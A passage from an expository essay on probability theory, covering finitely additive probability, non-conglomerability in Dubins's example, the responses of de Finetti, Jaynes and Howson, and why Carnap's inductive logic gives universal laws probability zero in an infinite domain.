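P_c is countably additive and P_d is purely finitely additive, which means that the only non-negative countably additive function that never exceeds P_d is the constant 0. Each P uniquely determines α, β and any part whose weight isn't zero. In Dubins's example β is 1/2, because the distribution under B is countably additive and the one under A is purely finitely additive.

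No violation can be larger than β. Suppose P(A) exceeds P(A | C) by at least b for every cell C of a countable partition. Each piece "A and C" then has a probability of at most (P(A) − b) × P(C). The cells' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the pieces of A add up to at most P(A) − b. Together with "not A", these pieces form another countable partition, whose probabilities add up to at most 1 − b. But P_c is countably additive, so it contributes its full weight α to the total for any countable partition. The total is therefore at least α, which is 1 − β, so b is at most β. Dubins's example reaches this maximum, since the probability of A drops from 1/2 to 0.

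Schervish and colleagues also prove that if β is positive, some event and some countable partition produce a violation as close to β as one likes. This half of the theorem assumes that every countable union of events is also an event. The proof in effect builds a copy of Dubins's example inside P. It uses an event E that has probability close to β but can be split into countably many pieces whose probabilities add up to a tiny total. It then combines these pieces with many times more probable pieces from outside E, so that E has only a small share of each cell's probability. If P takes only finitely many values, some cells must have probability 0. The theorem then assumes that every set has a probability and that conditional probabilities are consistent with one another even when the condition has probability 0.

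The theorem doesn't identify the partition in which conglomerability fails. For any finite list of partitions, some purely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them, so a statistician interested in only a few experiments might never meet a violation. However, averaging two conglomerable probabilities can create a violation. Someone certain of A and someone certain of B can both have conglomerable probabilities over the number on the screen, and Dubins's example is the average of those two probabilities.

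### Foregone conclusions, sure losses and unwanted evidence

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call what happens in Dubins's example "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". If you know that your probability for A will be lower tomorrow whatever you observe, it seems that today's probability must be too high. The probabilities in the example also make you vulnerable to a sure loss. *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2021) describes the argument, which uses called-off bets (bets that are void unless some condition holds).

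Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true. You give A a probability of 1/2, so 50 cents is a fair price for the ticket. For each number n, you should also be willing to promise, for free, to pay $1 if the screen displays n and A is true, because P(A | n) is 0. An opponent sells you the ticket for 50 cents and collects all these promises. If A is true, you win $1 on the ticket and pay $1 on one of the promises. If B is true, you win nothing and pay nothing. You lose 50 cents either way.

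De Finetti can object that this package contains infinitely many bets, as he did with the lottery. But two transactions can produce the same loss. You buy the ticket for 50 cents, look at the number, and sell the ticket for a penny because you are now certain the ticket is worthless. This version assumes that you will bet tomorrow according to today's conditional probabilities, which de Finetti's definition of coherence doesn't require.

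The third problem concerns evidence. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* presents it as a choice, which we can apply to Dubins's machine. You can either take a bet that wins $1 if A is true and loses $1 if B is true, or pay 50 cents instead. Before you see the number, the bet has an expected value of 0, so you prefer it. After you see the number, you are certain that the bet loses $1, so you prefer to pay 50 cents. Deciding now is therefore worth 0 to you, and deciding after a free look at the screen is worth −50 cents, so you should be willing to pay up to 50 cents to avoid looking. This violates a principle that Pedersen and Wheeler name after the statistician I. J. Good, which forbids turning down free information relevant to a decision.

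Pedersen and Wheeler deny that the principle is binding, and point out that people with imprecise probabilities can violate it even in a finite problem. Suppose all you know about the probability of an event G is that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and someone tosses a fair coin that is independent of G. Let E be the event that G occurs and the coin lands heads, or that neither happens. E has a probability of exactly 1/2, whatever the probability of G is. But once you know that the coin landed heads, E occurs only if G does, so its probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The same is true for tails. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose you also judge each option by its lowest possible expected value. A bet that wins $1 if E occurs and otherwise loses $1 is worth 0 before the toss, so you prefer it to paying 50 cents. Once you know how the coin landed, the bet's lowest expected value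 is 0.1 × $1 − 0.9 × $1 = −80 cents, so you would rather pay 50 cents than keep the bet, whichever side came up.

According to Pedersen and Wheeler, theorists usually blame the decision rule when dilation makes evidence unwelcome but blame the probabilities in cases like Dubins's, and there are no good grounds for this difference. However, the problem with dilation disappears if the person has an exact probability for G and maximizes expected value. The person in Dubins's example already does both, so the only things left to blame are the probabilities themselves and the assumption that the person will update on the evidence in the usual way.

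Violations also arise in practical statistics. Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a range that will contain the next observation with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires only that every ordering of the observations be equally likely. In the simplest case, the first n observations divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and the next observation is equally likely to fall into each. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who adopts these probabilities as beliefs, and keeps doing so as observations accumulate, violates conglomerability.

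Two observations, Y1 and Y2, that are never equal are enough to show the conflict with countable additivity. Given any value of Y1, the rule says that Y2 is higher with probability 1/2. Let t be any number. If we could average over the values of Y1, then "Y1 exceeds t and Y2 is higher still" would be half as probable as "Y1 exceeds t". The same would be true with Y1 and Y2 exchanged. Adding the two halves shows that "both exceed t" would be as probable as "Y1 exceeds t", so Y2 would be certain to exceed t if Y1 did. By symmetry, the reverse would also be certain. If this were certain for every rational number t at once, Y1 and Y2 would have to be equal, which contradicts the assumption. Datta and colleagues recommend using conformal ranges as a final check on a prediction, and a countably additive model for beliefs that will be updated later.

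### Accepting the violations

De Finetti accepted the result of Dubins's example. He compared it to other surprises in passing from the finite to the infinite, which "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also proposed a different way of betting, in which you choose a number i, then bet on B if the number on the screen is at most i and on A if it is higher. If A is true, the number is certain to be higher than i, so you win. If B is true, you lose only if the number is higher than i, which has probability 1/2^(i+1). Your overall chance of losing is therefore 1/2^(i+2), or 1 in 4,096 if i is 10. A larger i always lowers this chance, so there is no best choice of i.

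This is good advice, but Howson objects that it doesn't resolve the conflict between the probabilities. The comparison with ordinary Bayesian updating in fact counts against de Finetti's view. Someone who updates will bet on B whatever the number is, but has only a 1/2 chance of winning. So following your conditional probabilities when the evidence comes in is a bad policy by your own present probabilities.

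One can conclude that people shouldn't always update by conditional probability. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) offers a geometric resolution that allows merely finitely additive probabilities and draws on temporal coherence. According to Datta and colleagues, temporal coherence requires your present probability to equal your present expectation of your future one. If your probability for A is 1/2 today, you can't be certain that it will be 0 tomorrow, so you can't plan to update by conditional probability on every possible number. Howson calls giving up this rule "a strategy of despair", because it is the Bayesian account of how people learn from experience.

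Specialists in imprecise probability also disagree about this. Peter Walley's theory requires conglomerability, but Peter Williams's theory follows de Finetti and does not. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) argues against ruling out violations in advance.

The arguments about bets and future beliefs have less force for logical probability, which needn't guide anyone's actions. But Dubins's example is strange even as a set of relations between statements. A standard way to reason is to divide a problem into cases and show that the same conclusion holds in each. Here, the premise states that some number will appear, and for every n, adding "the number is n" makes A certainly false, yet A has probability 1/2 on the premise alone.

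Reasoning by cases can fail for all-or-nothing beliefs even in a finite problem. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, studies a rule by which you believe the strongest statement that stays above some threshold of probability, such as 1/2, whatever compatible evidence you receive, along with everything that follows from it. Suppose there are four possibilities:

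| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Case 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If you learn that case 1 holds, the conclusion has probability 0.6, and no further evidence compatible with the conclusion can lower that to 1/2. You therefore believe the conclusion, and you would also believe it if you learned that case 2 holds. But if you don't know which case holds, you don't believe it, because evidence that ruled out only the conclusion's 0.3 probability in case 2 would leave it with a probability of 0.3/0.7, which is less than 1/2. The conclusion has probability 0.6 in each case and 0.6 overall, so the probabilities are conglomerable. The failure comes from the rule that turns them into beliefs, so it doesn't make Dubins's example any more acceptable.

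### Jaynes's diagnosis

Jaynes denied that non-conglomerability was a real phenomenon. He attributed it to calculating directly on an infinite set instead of following his rule that "passage to a limit should always be the last operation". In a finite set, the unconditional probability always lies within the range of the conditional ones, and he concluded that the same must hold for any infinite set that we approach as a well-defined limit of finite sets.

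This diagnosis fits the rectangular array well. The probability that i is less than j depends on the ratio r, and starting with the infinite array discards r. Jaynes also objects that a violation requires a definite unconditional probability, and that nobody has calculated one for the infinite array. The conditional probabilities also depend on how the limit is taken. If M and N are equal and we count the columns from the far end, so that i = N − k with k fixed, the conditional probability is k/N, which approaches 0 instead of 1, so the same partition can seem to support either answer. Although the infinite array has no far end, the choice of which end to keep is part of the limiting process, which Jaynes says must be specified.

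His other example, from the statistician Mervyn Stone, involves a four-sided die with faces labelled e+, e−, μ+ and μ−. Someone rolls it repeatedly and records the results, but erases any adjacent e+ and e−, and likewise any adjacent μ+ and μ−. If you know the record before the last roll, the probability that the last roll caused an erasure is 1/4, or 0 if that record was blank. If you know only the final record, and it isn't blank, it could have come from four earlier records. One was a symbol shorter, and the other three were a symbol longer and lost that symbol in an erasure. If all earlier records are equally probable, the probability of an erasure is 3/4. If the final record is blank, all four possible earlier records lead to an erasure, so the probability is 1. Partitioning by the earlier record therefore gives an unconditional probability of at most 1/4, while partitioning by the final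 record gives at least 3/4.

Jaynes points out that fair rolls don't make all records equally probable. By his estimate, about 10^14 different sequences of 40 rolls lead to any given record of length 20, but only one leads to any given record of length 40. The two calculations therefore use different premises. With exactly two rolls, 4 of the 16 sequences end in an erasure and leave a blank record, and the other 12 leave two symbols. The probability of an erasure is 1 given a blank record and 0 given any other, which averages to 1/4, the unconditional probability.

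Dubins's example is harder for Jaynes. Suppose that under A the machine runs an ordinary lottery with N tickets, numbered from 0 to N − 1, while B stays the same. For any n below N, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | n) = 1/(1 + N/2^(n+1)).

| Tickets (N) | Given n = 0 | Given n = 9 | Given n = 19 | Given n = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.506 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.512 | 0.999 |
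| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.518 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any finite number of tickets, low numbers are evidence for B and high numbers are evidence for A, and the conditional probabilities average to 1/2. The number at which the evidence starts to favour A rises as N grows, so each column eventually approaches 0, while the probability of A stays at 1/2. Each probability has a definite limit, with no forgotten ratio, but the limits together violate conglomerability.

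Jaynes could answer that we should take the limit of the whole range of conditional probabilities, not of each one separately. In each row the range extends from almost 0 to almost 1, so its limit contains 1/2. That is correct, but it doesn't tell someone who has seen the number 9 what to believe, because the answer depends on N. A person who knows only that N is large can't tell whether 9 supports A or B. Jaynes would say that the premise has to include this information. He would then be rejecting the premise of an infinite lottery rather than finding a mistake in the calculation.

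### Howson's rule

Howson accepts that a problem can be infinite but adds a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each of countably many statements has probability 1, then so does the statement that all of them are true. In Dubins's example, "not A" has probability 1 given any n, so the statement "if the number is n, then A is false" must also have probability 1. By Howson's rule, it is certain that all these statements are true. Some number is bound to appear, so it is certain that A is false, which contradicts A's prior probability of 1/2. The rule also excludes de Finetti's lottery on its own, since the rule would make it certain that no ticket wins.

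Howson argues for the rule on the grounds that deduction should preserve certainty. Finite additivity ensures this in first-order logic, where a conclusion never needs more than finitely many premises, but not in languages with infinitely long conjunctions. Howson's rule is the weakest one that ensures, in such languages, that every consequence of countably many certain premises is also certain.

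*The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) describes a simple case that the rule forbids, a finitely additive probability by which an event has no chance of occurring on any particular trial but is certain to occur on some trial. For every question that finitely many trials can settle, its probabilities are the same as if the event were certain never to occur. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* shows more generally that a merely finitely additive probability can agree exactly with a countably additive one on all finite information. Counting truth assignments determines probabilities only for finite information, so we can't use it to decide whether to adopt Howson's rule. We need a separate argument for that, such as the one about deduction.

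The rule is also too weak to remove the problem that motivates it. Suppose that under A the machine usually runs the infinite lottery, but with probability 1/99 tosses the coin as it would under B. The probability of n given A is then 1/99 of its probability given B, so

P(A | n) = (1/99)/(1/99 + 1) = 1/100

for every n. You begin with a probability of 1/2 for A and know that any observation will reduce it to 1/100. Howson's rule has no objection, because every combination of a hypothesis and a number now has a positive probability. The only statement with probability 1 is the one that is true in every possible case, so no list of certainties can lead to a contradiction. The conclusion is no longer quite foregone, but the sure loss and the aversion to free evidence are almost as large as before.

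Countable additivity excludes this version too. Howson left open whether to adopt countable additivity, since he didn't think the strangeness of non-conglomerability was reason enough. If he is right, the strangeness of Dubins's original example isn't reason enough to adopt the weaker rule either, and the argument about deduction has to justify that rule on its own.

### Does the argument prove too much?

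Conglomerability seems just as reasonable for uncountable partitions as for countable ones, but countably additive probabilities can violate it when the partition is uncountable. In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, for example, the zone within 30 degrees of a sphere's equator has an unconditional probability of 1/2. Conglomerability fails if, by symmetry, the zone is given a probability of 1/3 conditional on each meridian.

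*Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) extends the 1984 theorem to such partitions. For an uncountable size of infinity κ, a probability is κ-additive if, roughly, the sum rule holds for κ mutually exclusive events. The paper proves that any probability that isn't κ-additive violates conglomerability in some partition with at most κ cells. The proof assumes that enough events have probabilities and that κ is not weakly inaccessible, which excludes certain infinities so large that their existence can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory.

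The theorem also relies on de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, which allows any possible event to serve as a condition, even one with probability 0. The conditional probabilities must be finitely additive, give the condition itself a probability of 1, and obey the product rule. Under Kolmogorov's theory, countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in general, because the conditional probabilities across a partition must average to the unconditional probability. Stewart and Nielsen list disadvantages of Kolmogorov's theory besides the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suitable conditional probabilities don't always exist, and those that do may fail to give a cell probability 1 conditional on that cell.

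Opponents of countable additivity use the theorem to argue that conglomerability can't be a general requirement. Under de Finetti and Dubins's theory, satisfying it in every partition would require additivity for every size of infinity. This would rule out the uniform distribution over an interval, which hardly anyone is willing to give up. Anyone who tolerates violations in uncountable partitions needs to explain why they are intolerable in countable ones.

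Easwaran proposed a comparative principle that supports countable additivity but nothing stronger. It says that no probability function may give every cell of a partition a lower probability than some other probability function does. Dubins's example violates it, because n has probability 1/2^(n+2) there, while the distribution conditional on B gives every n twice that. A countably additive function can't violate it on a countable partition, because its cell probabilities already add up to 1 and another function's can't add up to more. No function can violate it on an uncountable partition, because the other function would have to give every cell a positive probability, which is impossible.

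Stewart and Nielsen prove that in any single partition whose cells all have positive probability, the Comparative Principle is equivalent to the averaging formula and strictly stronger than conglomerability. They conclude that the principle won't persuade anyone who already accepts violations of conglomerability. In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) question whether the principle requires only countable additivity. They show that if it also applies to Easwaran's rankings, which place every possible event above the impossible one, it requires additivity for every size of infinity and excludes Easwaran's own example, which is based on the uniform distribution.

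Howson's rule faces a similar objection. For a point chosen at random from an interval, "the point is not x" has probability 1 for each x, but together these statements imply that no point was chosen. If deduction preserves certainty, it is not obvious why it should do so only for countable sets of premises. Howson replies that every measurement places a quantity in an interval of nonzero width, not at an exact value, and that a partition of the line can contain only countably many such intervals.

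That is a good reason to treat the two kinds of partition differently when the cells represent possible observations. Every cell in Dubins's example has positive probability, and you could look at the screen and lose the money, whereas nobody could carry out the corresponding experiment on the sphere. But a logical probability also has to cover premises that nobody could observe, and it can't be defined relative to a partition, as conditional probability is in Kolmogorov's theory. If it has a value for every consistent premise and satisfies the rules of de Finetti and Dubins, countable additivity will make it conglomerable in countable partitions whose cells have positive probability, but conglomerability will still fail on the sphere and in similar cases.

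## Why do general laws tend to get probability zero in an infinite domain?

A law such as "all ravens are black" is a claim about every individual, and its probability usually shrinks as the number of individuals grows. Rudolf Carnap's theory of logical probability gives such laws a probability of exactly zero in an infinite universe, and evidence can't raise it. The law's probability given the evidence is at most its prior probability divided by the probability of the evidence, and zero divided by any positive number is zero.

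### From finite languages to an infinite one

Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), starts with a series of languages L_N, each with names for N individuals, a1 to aN, and predicates for their properties and relations. A state-description is a truth assignment to the simple sentences, such as "a1 is F". With a single property F, there are 2^N state-descriptions. Carnap gives each a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and conditional probabilities are the usual ratios.

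The infinite language L∞ has a name for each of infinitely many individuals. Carnap defines a sentence's probability in L∞ as the limit of its probabilities in L_N as N grows, if there is a limit, rather than assigning weights directly to the state-descriptions of L∞. In L_N, "everything is F" is a finite conjunction with one clause for each of the N individuals. Its probability in L∞ is therefore the limit of the probabilities that the first N individuals are all F, a requirement later known as the Gaifman condition.

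The result depends on the weights. The simplest choice is to make them equal, and Carnap believed Ludwig Wittgenstein had this in mind in the *Tractatus*. The resulting function, later written c†, is the counting rule without any background premise. "Everything is F" is true in one state-description out of 2^N, so its prior probability is 2^−N, which approaches zero quickly as N grows.

Carnap rejected c† because it allows no learning from experience. Suppose there are 101 individuals and the first 100 are all F. Two state-descriptions fit this evidence, one in which the last individual is F and one in which it isn't. They have equal weights, so the probability that the last individual is F is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if none of the first 100 had been F.

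Carnap's preferred function, c*, groups together state-descriptions that differ only in which individual has which name. With one property, each group contains the state-descriptions with a given number of Fs, so there are N + 1 groups. Each group receives the same weight, which its members share equally. For four individuals, the weights are as follows:

| Individuals that are F | State-descriptions | Weight of each under c† | Weight of each under c* |
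|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Uniform worlds get more weight under c*, and this makes learning possible. If the first three individuals are F, the two remaining state-descriptions have weights of 1/5 and 1/20, so the fourth individual is F with probability 4/5. In general, if the first n individuals are F, the next is F with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Carnap thought there were compelling reasons to treat all individuals alike, but none as strong for giving the groups equal weight, so the case for c* had to rest on its consequences.

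### A thousand favourable cases

"Everything is F" is true in only one of the N + 1 groups, so its prior probability under c* is 1/(N + 1). This is much more than 2^−N, but it also approaches zero as N grows, because each new individual adds another group.

Suppose there are a million individuals, and the first thousand have all turned out to be F. The next one is F with probability 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. The law requires the other 999,000 individuals to be F as well, so we have to multiply a long series of such fractions:

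1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003 × ... × 1,000,000/1,000,001 = 1,001/1,000,001.

Given n favourable cases among N individuals, a general law has probability (n + 1)/(N + 1). The evidence multiplies the prior probability by n + 1, but for any fixed n the law's probability still approaches zero as N grows.

Laws that exclude more kinds of individuals are even less probable. When the language has several properties, Carnap divides individuals into the kinds it can distinguish, such as black ravens and non-black ravens. After n favourable cases among N individuals, a law that excludes w kinds has a probability of roughly (n/N)^w, provided n and N are large compared with the number of kinds. With a thousand favourable cases among a million individuals, a law that excludes three kinds therefore has a probability of about one in a billion.

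In 1952 Carnap replaced c* with a whole family of functions, the λ-continuum. For a single property, if s of the n observed individuals are F, the next one is F with probability

(s + λ/2)/(n + λ).

The number λ determines how slowly observations change the initial value of 1/2. Setting λ to 2 gives c*, and letting it grow without limit gives c†. When λ is small, a few observations count for a lot, which makes the law considerably more probable in a finite domain, but its probability in an infinite domain is still zero.

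| Individuals (N) | Law's prior under c† | Under c* | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | About 10^−301 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | About 10^−301,030 | 0.000001 | 0.24 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column also ends at zero because the chance of an exception shrinks too slowly. After n individuals that are all F, the next one is an exception with probability (λ/2)/(n + λ). This falls only about as fast as 1/n, so the sum of these chances grows without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. The probability that no exception occurs is at most e^−S, where S is the sum of the chances so far, so it approaches zero. The law avoids this result only if λ = 0, which gives it a prior probability of 1/2. But then a single observation makes it certain that all other individuals are like the first. Carnap thought such certainty hardly acceptable even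 after three observations.

By de Finetti's theorem, if a probability function treats infinitely many individuals alike, it behaves as if there were an unknown rate θ at which individuals are F, with each individual independent of the others once θ is known. The probability that the first N individuals are all F is then the average of θ^N over the prior distribution of θ. As N grows, θ^N approaches zero unless θ is exactly 1, so the law's probability equals the prior probability that θ = 1. Under c†, θ is certain to be 1/2. Under c*, θ is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so θ = 1 has probability zero. The same is true for other positive, finite values of λ, which also give continuous distributions. The law therefore gets probability zero because these functions either spread probability smoothly over θ or exclude θ = 1 altogether; treating individuals alike doesn't by itself force this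 result.

### Predictions without laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists this zero probability as one of the better-known problems with Carnap's account. Carnap responded that people rarely need the probability of a law. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable means only that it will hold for a particular bridge, not that it has no exceptions anywhere in space and time. Carnap therefore measured a law's reliability by its "instance confirmation", the probability that one new individual will conform to it. After a thousand favourable cases this is 1,001/1,002, whatever the size of the universe.

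For conditional laws such as "all swans are white", Carnap used "qualified-instance confirmation", the probability that the next thing will be white, given that it is a swan. This refinement is needed because someone who has seen a million things, none of them a swan, can be almost certain that the next thing won't be a non-white swan, but has learned nothing about the colour of swans. Under c*, the qualified-instance confirmation is still 1/2 for this observer, and rises to 1,001/1,002 after a thousand white swans.

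This works for the next bridge, but less well for the wider predictions that Carnap also wanted it to cover, such as those about all the bridges that engineers will build in the next thousand years. After n favourable cases, c* gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will all be favourable. After 1,000 bridges without a failure, the probability that the next 1,000 will also have no failures is therefore only about 1/2.

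Instance confirmation also measures something different from belief in a law. After a thousand white swans and one black one, the next swan is white with probability 1,001/1,003, yet the law that all swans are white is certainly false. Instance confirmation is useful for finding a good rule of thumb, but it isn't enough for a scientist who wants to know whether the law is true.

Instance confirmation leaves another oddity in place. Carnap proved that, if the predicates stand only for properties, c* gives every sentence without names a probability of 0 or 1 in the infinite language. "Something is not F" therefore has probability 1 before any observations, and still has probability 1 after a billion observed Fs. It's hard to see how logic alone could make anyone certain that something is not F.

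### Popper's defence of zero

Karl Popper thought that zero was the correct probability for a general law in an infinite domain. In his view, scientists look for theories that exclude a great deal, and the more a theory excludes, the less probable it is. Scientists should therefore judge a theory by whether it survives severe tests, not by whether it is highly probable. Popper also argued that the instances of a law are logically independent, so they should be probabilistically independent under a logical probability. If each instance has the same probability p, less than 1, then the law has probability p^N in a domain of N individuals, which approaches zero as N grows.

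The first point, that a stronger theory can't be more probable than a weaker one it implies, is correct, but it doesn't explain why a law should have probability zero. It is equally true in a finite domain, where both theories can have positive probabilities.

The second argument makes a questionable inference from logical independence to probabilistic independence. Logical independence means only that every combination of truth values is possible. Learning one value can still change the probabilities of the others, as it does under c*, which is a consistent probability function. Probabilistic independence is also a strong assumption to make before seeing any evidence, rather than a neutral one. With p = 1/2, it implies that the share of Fs is certain to approach one half in the long run.

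Rival laws that all have probability zero also cannot be ranked by probability. Carnap acknowledged this and proposed comparing them by their instance confirmation. Popper could compare them by their content and the tests they had passed, but those comparisons do not measure how probable the laws are.

### Reserving some probability for laws

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys took the opposite view in the early 1920s. If scientists can become confident in a law by observing its instances, the law must have had a positive probability to begin with. The simplest version gives "everything is F" a prior probability of 1/2 and distributes the other half as c* does.

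If the law is true, the first n individuals are certain to be F. Otherwise, they are all F with probability 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the law's probability after n favourable cases is therefore

(1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After a thousand cases, the law's probability is 1,001/1,002, which by coincidence is the figure c* gives to the next instance alone. The next instance now fails with a probability of only about one in a million. The next thousand individuals are all F with probability 0.9995 instead of 1/2, so an engineer can again plan for more than one bridge.

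The law's prior probability makes a large difference at first. If the prior is one in a million instead of 1/2, a thousand favourable cases raise the law's probability only to about 0.001, and it takes a million to reach 1/2. But with any positive prior, the probability eventually approaches 1 if no exception turns up.

Jaakko Hintikka extended this approach in the 1960s to languages with several properties. Hintikka's systems begin with hypotheses about which kinds of individual exist at all. For ravens and blackness there are four possible kinds:

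- black ravens
- non-black ravens
- black things that aren't ravens
- other things that aren't black

At least one kind must exist, which leaves 15 hypotheses. Suppose they have equal priors, and that each distributes its probability over the kinds it allows as c* would. After n individuals have been observed, including every kind except non-black ravens, only two hypotheses remain. One says that only the three observed kinds exist, in which case all ravens are black, and the other says that all four exist. The three-kind hypothesis made the observations more probable because it assigned no probability to non-black ravens. Its probability is now (n + 3)/(n + 6), which is about 0.997 after a thousand observations.

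This is closer to how scientists reason than counting favourable cases, because a law gains support as the evidence eliminates its rivals. But Hintikka's systems also contain an adjustable number, α, that determines how much prior probability goes to hypotheses that exclude some kinds. As α goes to infinity, that probability goes to zero, as in Carnap's system. Sandy Zabell's *Confirming universal generalizations* constructs a continuum that differs from Carnap's only in that it can confirm such laws. General laws can therefore have positive priors with little change to the rest of the theory, but the mathematics doesn't determine how large those priors should be.

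### Changing the rule as evidence comes in

Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, proposes keeping Carnap's formula but adjusting λ on the basis of the evidence, instead of reserving a prior for the law. Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, sets out the correction rule in detail. After each observation, λ moves part of the way towards the best value for the sample so far. The more uniform the sample is, the lower that value, and it is 0 for a completely uniform sample.

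Suppose λ starts at 2, as in c*, and halves after each observation as long as every individual so far has been F. It falls to 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and the chance that the next individual is not F shrinks much faster than 1/n, so these chances have a finite sum. The probability of an endless series of Fs is then about 0.32, whereas it would be zero if λ stayed at 2.

The drawback is that the order of the observations matters. With the same settings, "F, F, not F" has a probability of 0.0375, but "F, not F, F" has one of 0.0625. This violates the equal treatment of individuals, the one feature of c* for which Carnap saw compelling reasons. Holm accepts that it matters when evidence arrives. Learning about two individuals together corrects λ once, while learning about them separately corrects it twice.

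An endless series of favourable observations is also different from the law itself, which still has a prior probability of zero on the ordinary understanding of truth. Holm equates the two by using a constructive account of truth, in which a statement is true only if someone could come to know that it is. Since people can observe the instances only one after another, the law then has the same probability as the series. This will not convince anyone who thinks a law could be true without anyone being able to check it.

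In 2021 Holm suggested another remedy for laws such as "all ravens are black", which is to assume that a significant part of the domain isn't ravens. Under c*, if half of the individuals are known not to be ravens, they already conform to the law, and its probability approaches 1/2 instead of zero as the domain grows. But "no raven is black" has the same probability, and observing any fixed number of black ravens leaves the limit for "all ravens are black" at 1/2, so the assumption doesn't make the law any easier to confirm under c*.

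### What belongs in the premise

Jaynes thought that "there is no 'general inductive rule'" of the kind Carnap had been looking for, because different inductive rules correspond to different prior information. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a metal expects every other sample to melt at the same temperature. A zoologist who has seen one white swan doesn't conclude that all swans are white, because zoologists know that colour often varies within a species.

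Van Horn agrees, and objects that c* makes "a1 is F" relevant to "a2 is F" although the two sentences have no symbol in common. This violates the requirement that irrelevant information change nothing. Van Horn shows how to approximate c* as closely as one likes by putting the connection between individuals into the premise. The construction extends the earlier two-ball urn to K balls, of which any number from 0 to K may be red, and each individual corresponds to a draw with replacement. Counting truth assignments gives every number of red balls the same probability, 1/(K + 1). As K grows, the probabilities for any fixed number of draws approach those of c*.

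The law is now "every draw is red", and its prior probability depends on which number grows first. If K, the number of balls, stays fixed while the number of draws grows, the probability of drawing only red approaches zero under every hypothesis except "all the balls are red", so the law's probability approaches 1/(K + 1). This is 1/3 for an urn with two balls and 1/100 for one with 99. If K goes to infinity first, the law's probability becomes 1/(N + 1) for N draws, which approaches zero as N grows. The zero in c* therefore results from assuming an infinitely fine range of possible success rates before considering infinitely many individuals.

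Jaynes and Van Horn are right that Carnap's two problems both come from the lack of a premise connecting the individuals. With a suitable premise, people can learn from experience and laws can have positive probabilities. But we can write a premise that gives the law any rational prior we like, and the counting rule doesn't determine which premise to write.

### Can logic justify a positive prior?

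One argument against giving laws probability zero appeals to regularity, the principle that every logically possible statement should have positive probability. The truth assignments of an infinite language can't all have positive probability because there are uncountably many of them, but people can write down only countably many laws, so this objection doesn't apply to laws. However, regularity conflicts with treating individuals alike. The statement that a1 is not F but everything else is F is consistent, and so is the corresponding statement about any other individual. Treating individuals alike makes these infinitely many statements equally probable. They are also mutually exclusive, so each must have probability zero, even if "everything is F" has probability 1/2. Anyone who reserves positive probability for exceptionless laws needs a reason to favour them over laws with one named exception.

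The usual reason for giving some laws higher priors than others is simplicity. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ordering possible laws by simplicity and giving simpler ones higher priors, so that the priors of the whole infinite list add up to no more than 1. The modern version is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to a sequence of observations if a shorter computer program can produce it. Xi Li's *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?* shows that adding this prior to inductive logic makes it possible to confirm that all ravens are black in any computable world where they are.

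This is a more principled choice than picking 1/2, but it doesn't follow from logic alone. A program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language multiplies the weights by at most a fixed factor, which becomes unimportant in the long run but can be large after any given number of observations. Also, no program can compute the prior exactly. Hilary Putnam proved that this kind of drawback is hard to avoid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, for any probability function that meets a certain computability condition, as c* does, there is a computable hypothesis whose probability won't approach 1 even if every observation agrees with it.

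The choice of predicates causes a similar problem. Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue", roughly, if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" start with equal priors, they will still be equally probable when the date arrives. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but in a language that starts with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", the definition of "green" needs the date instead. Carnap treated this as a question about which language to adopt. That choice has to be made before inductive logic can assign any probabilities, so a law's prior depends on it too.

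## Is it enough to treat every infinite problem as a limit of finite ones?

Limits of finite problems are enough for most calculations in science and statistics, but they leave some infinite problems without a unique answer. Jaynes recommended a finite-sets policy, under which every problem starts with a finite set of propositions and moves to an infinite set only through a limiting process that is "well-defined and well-behaved" (quoted in Van Horn).

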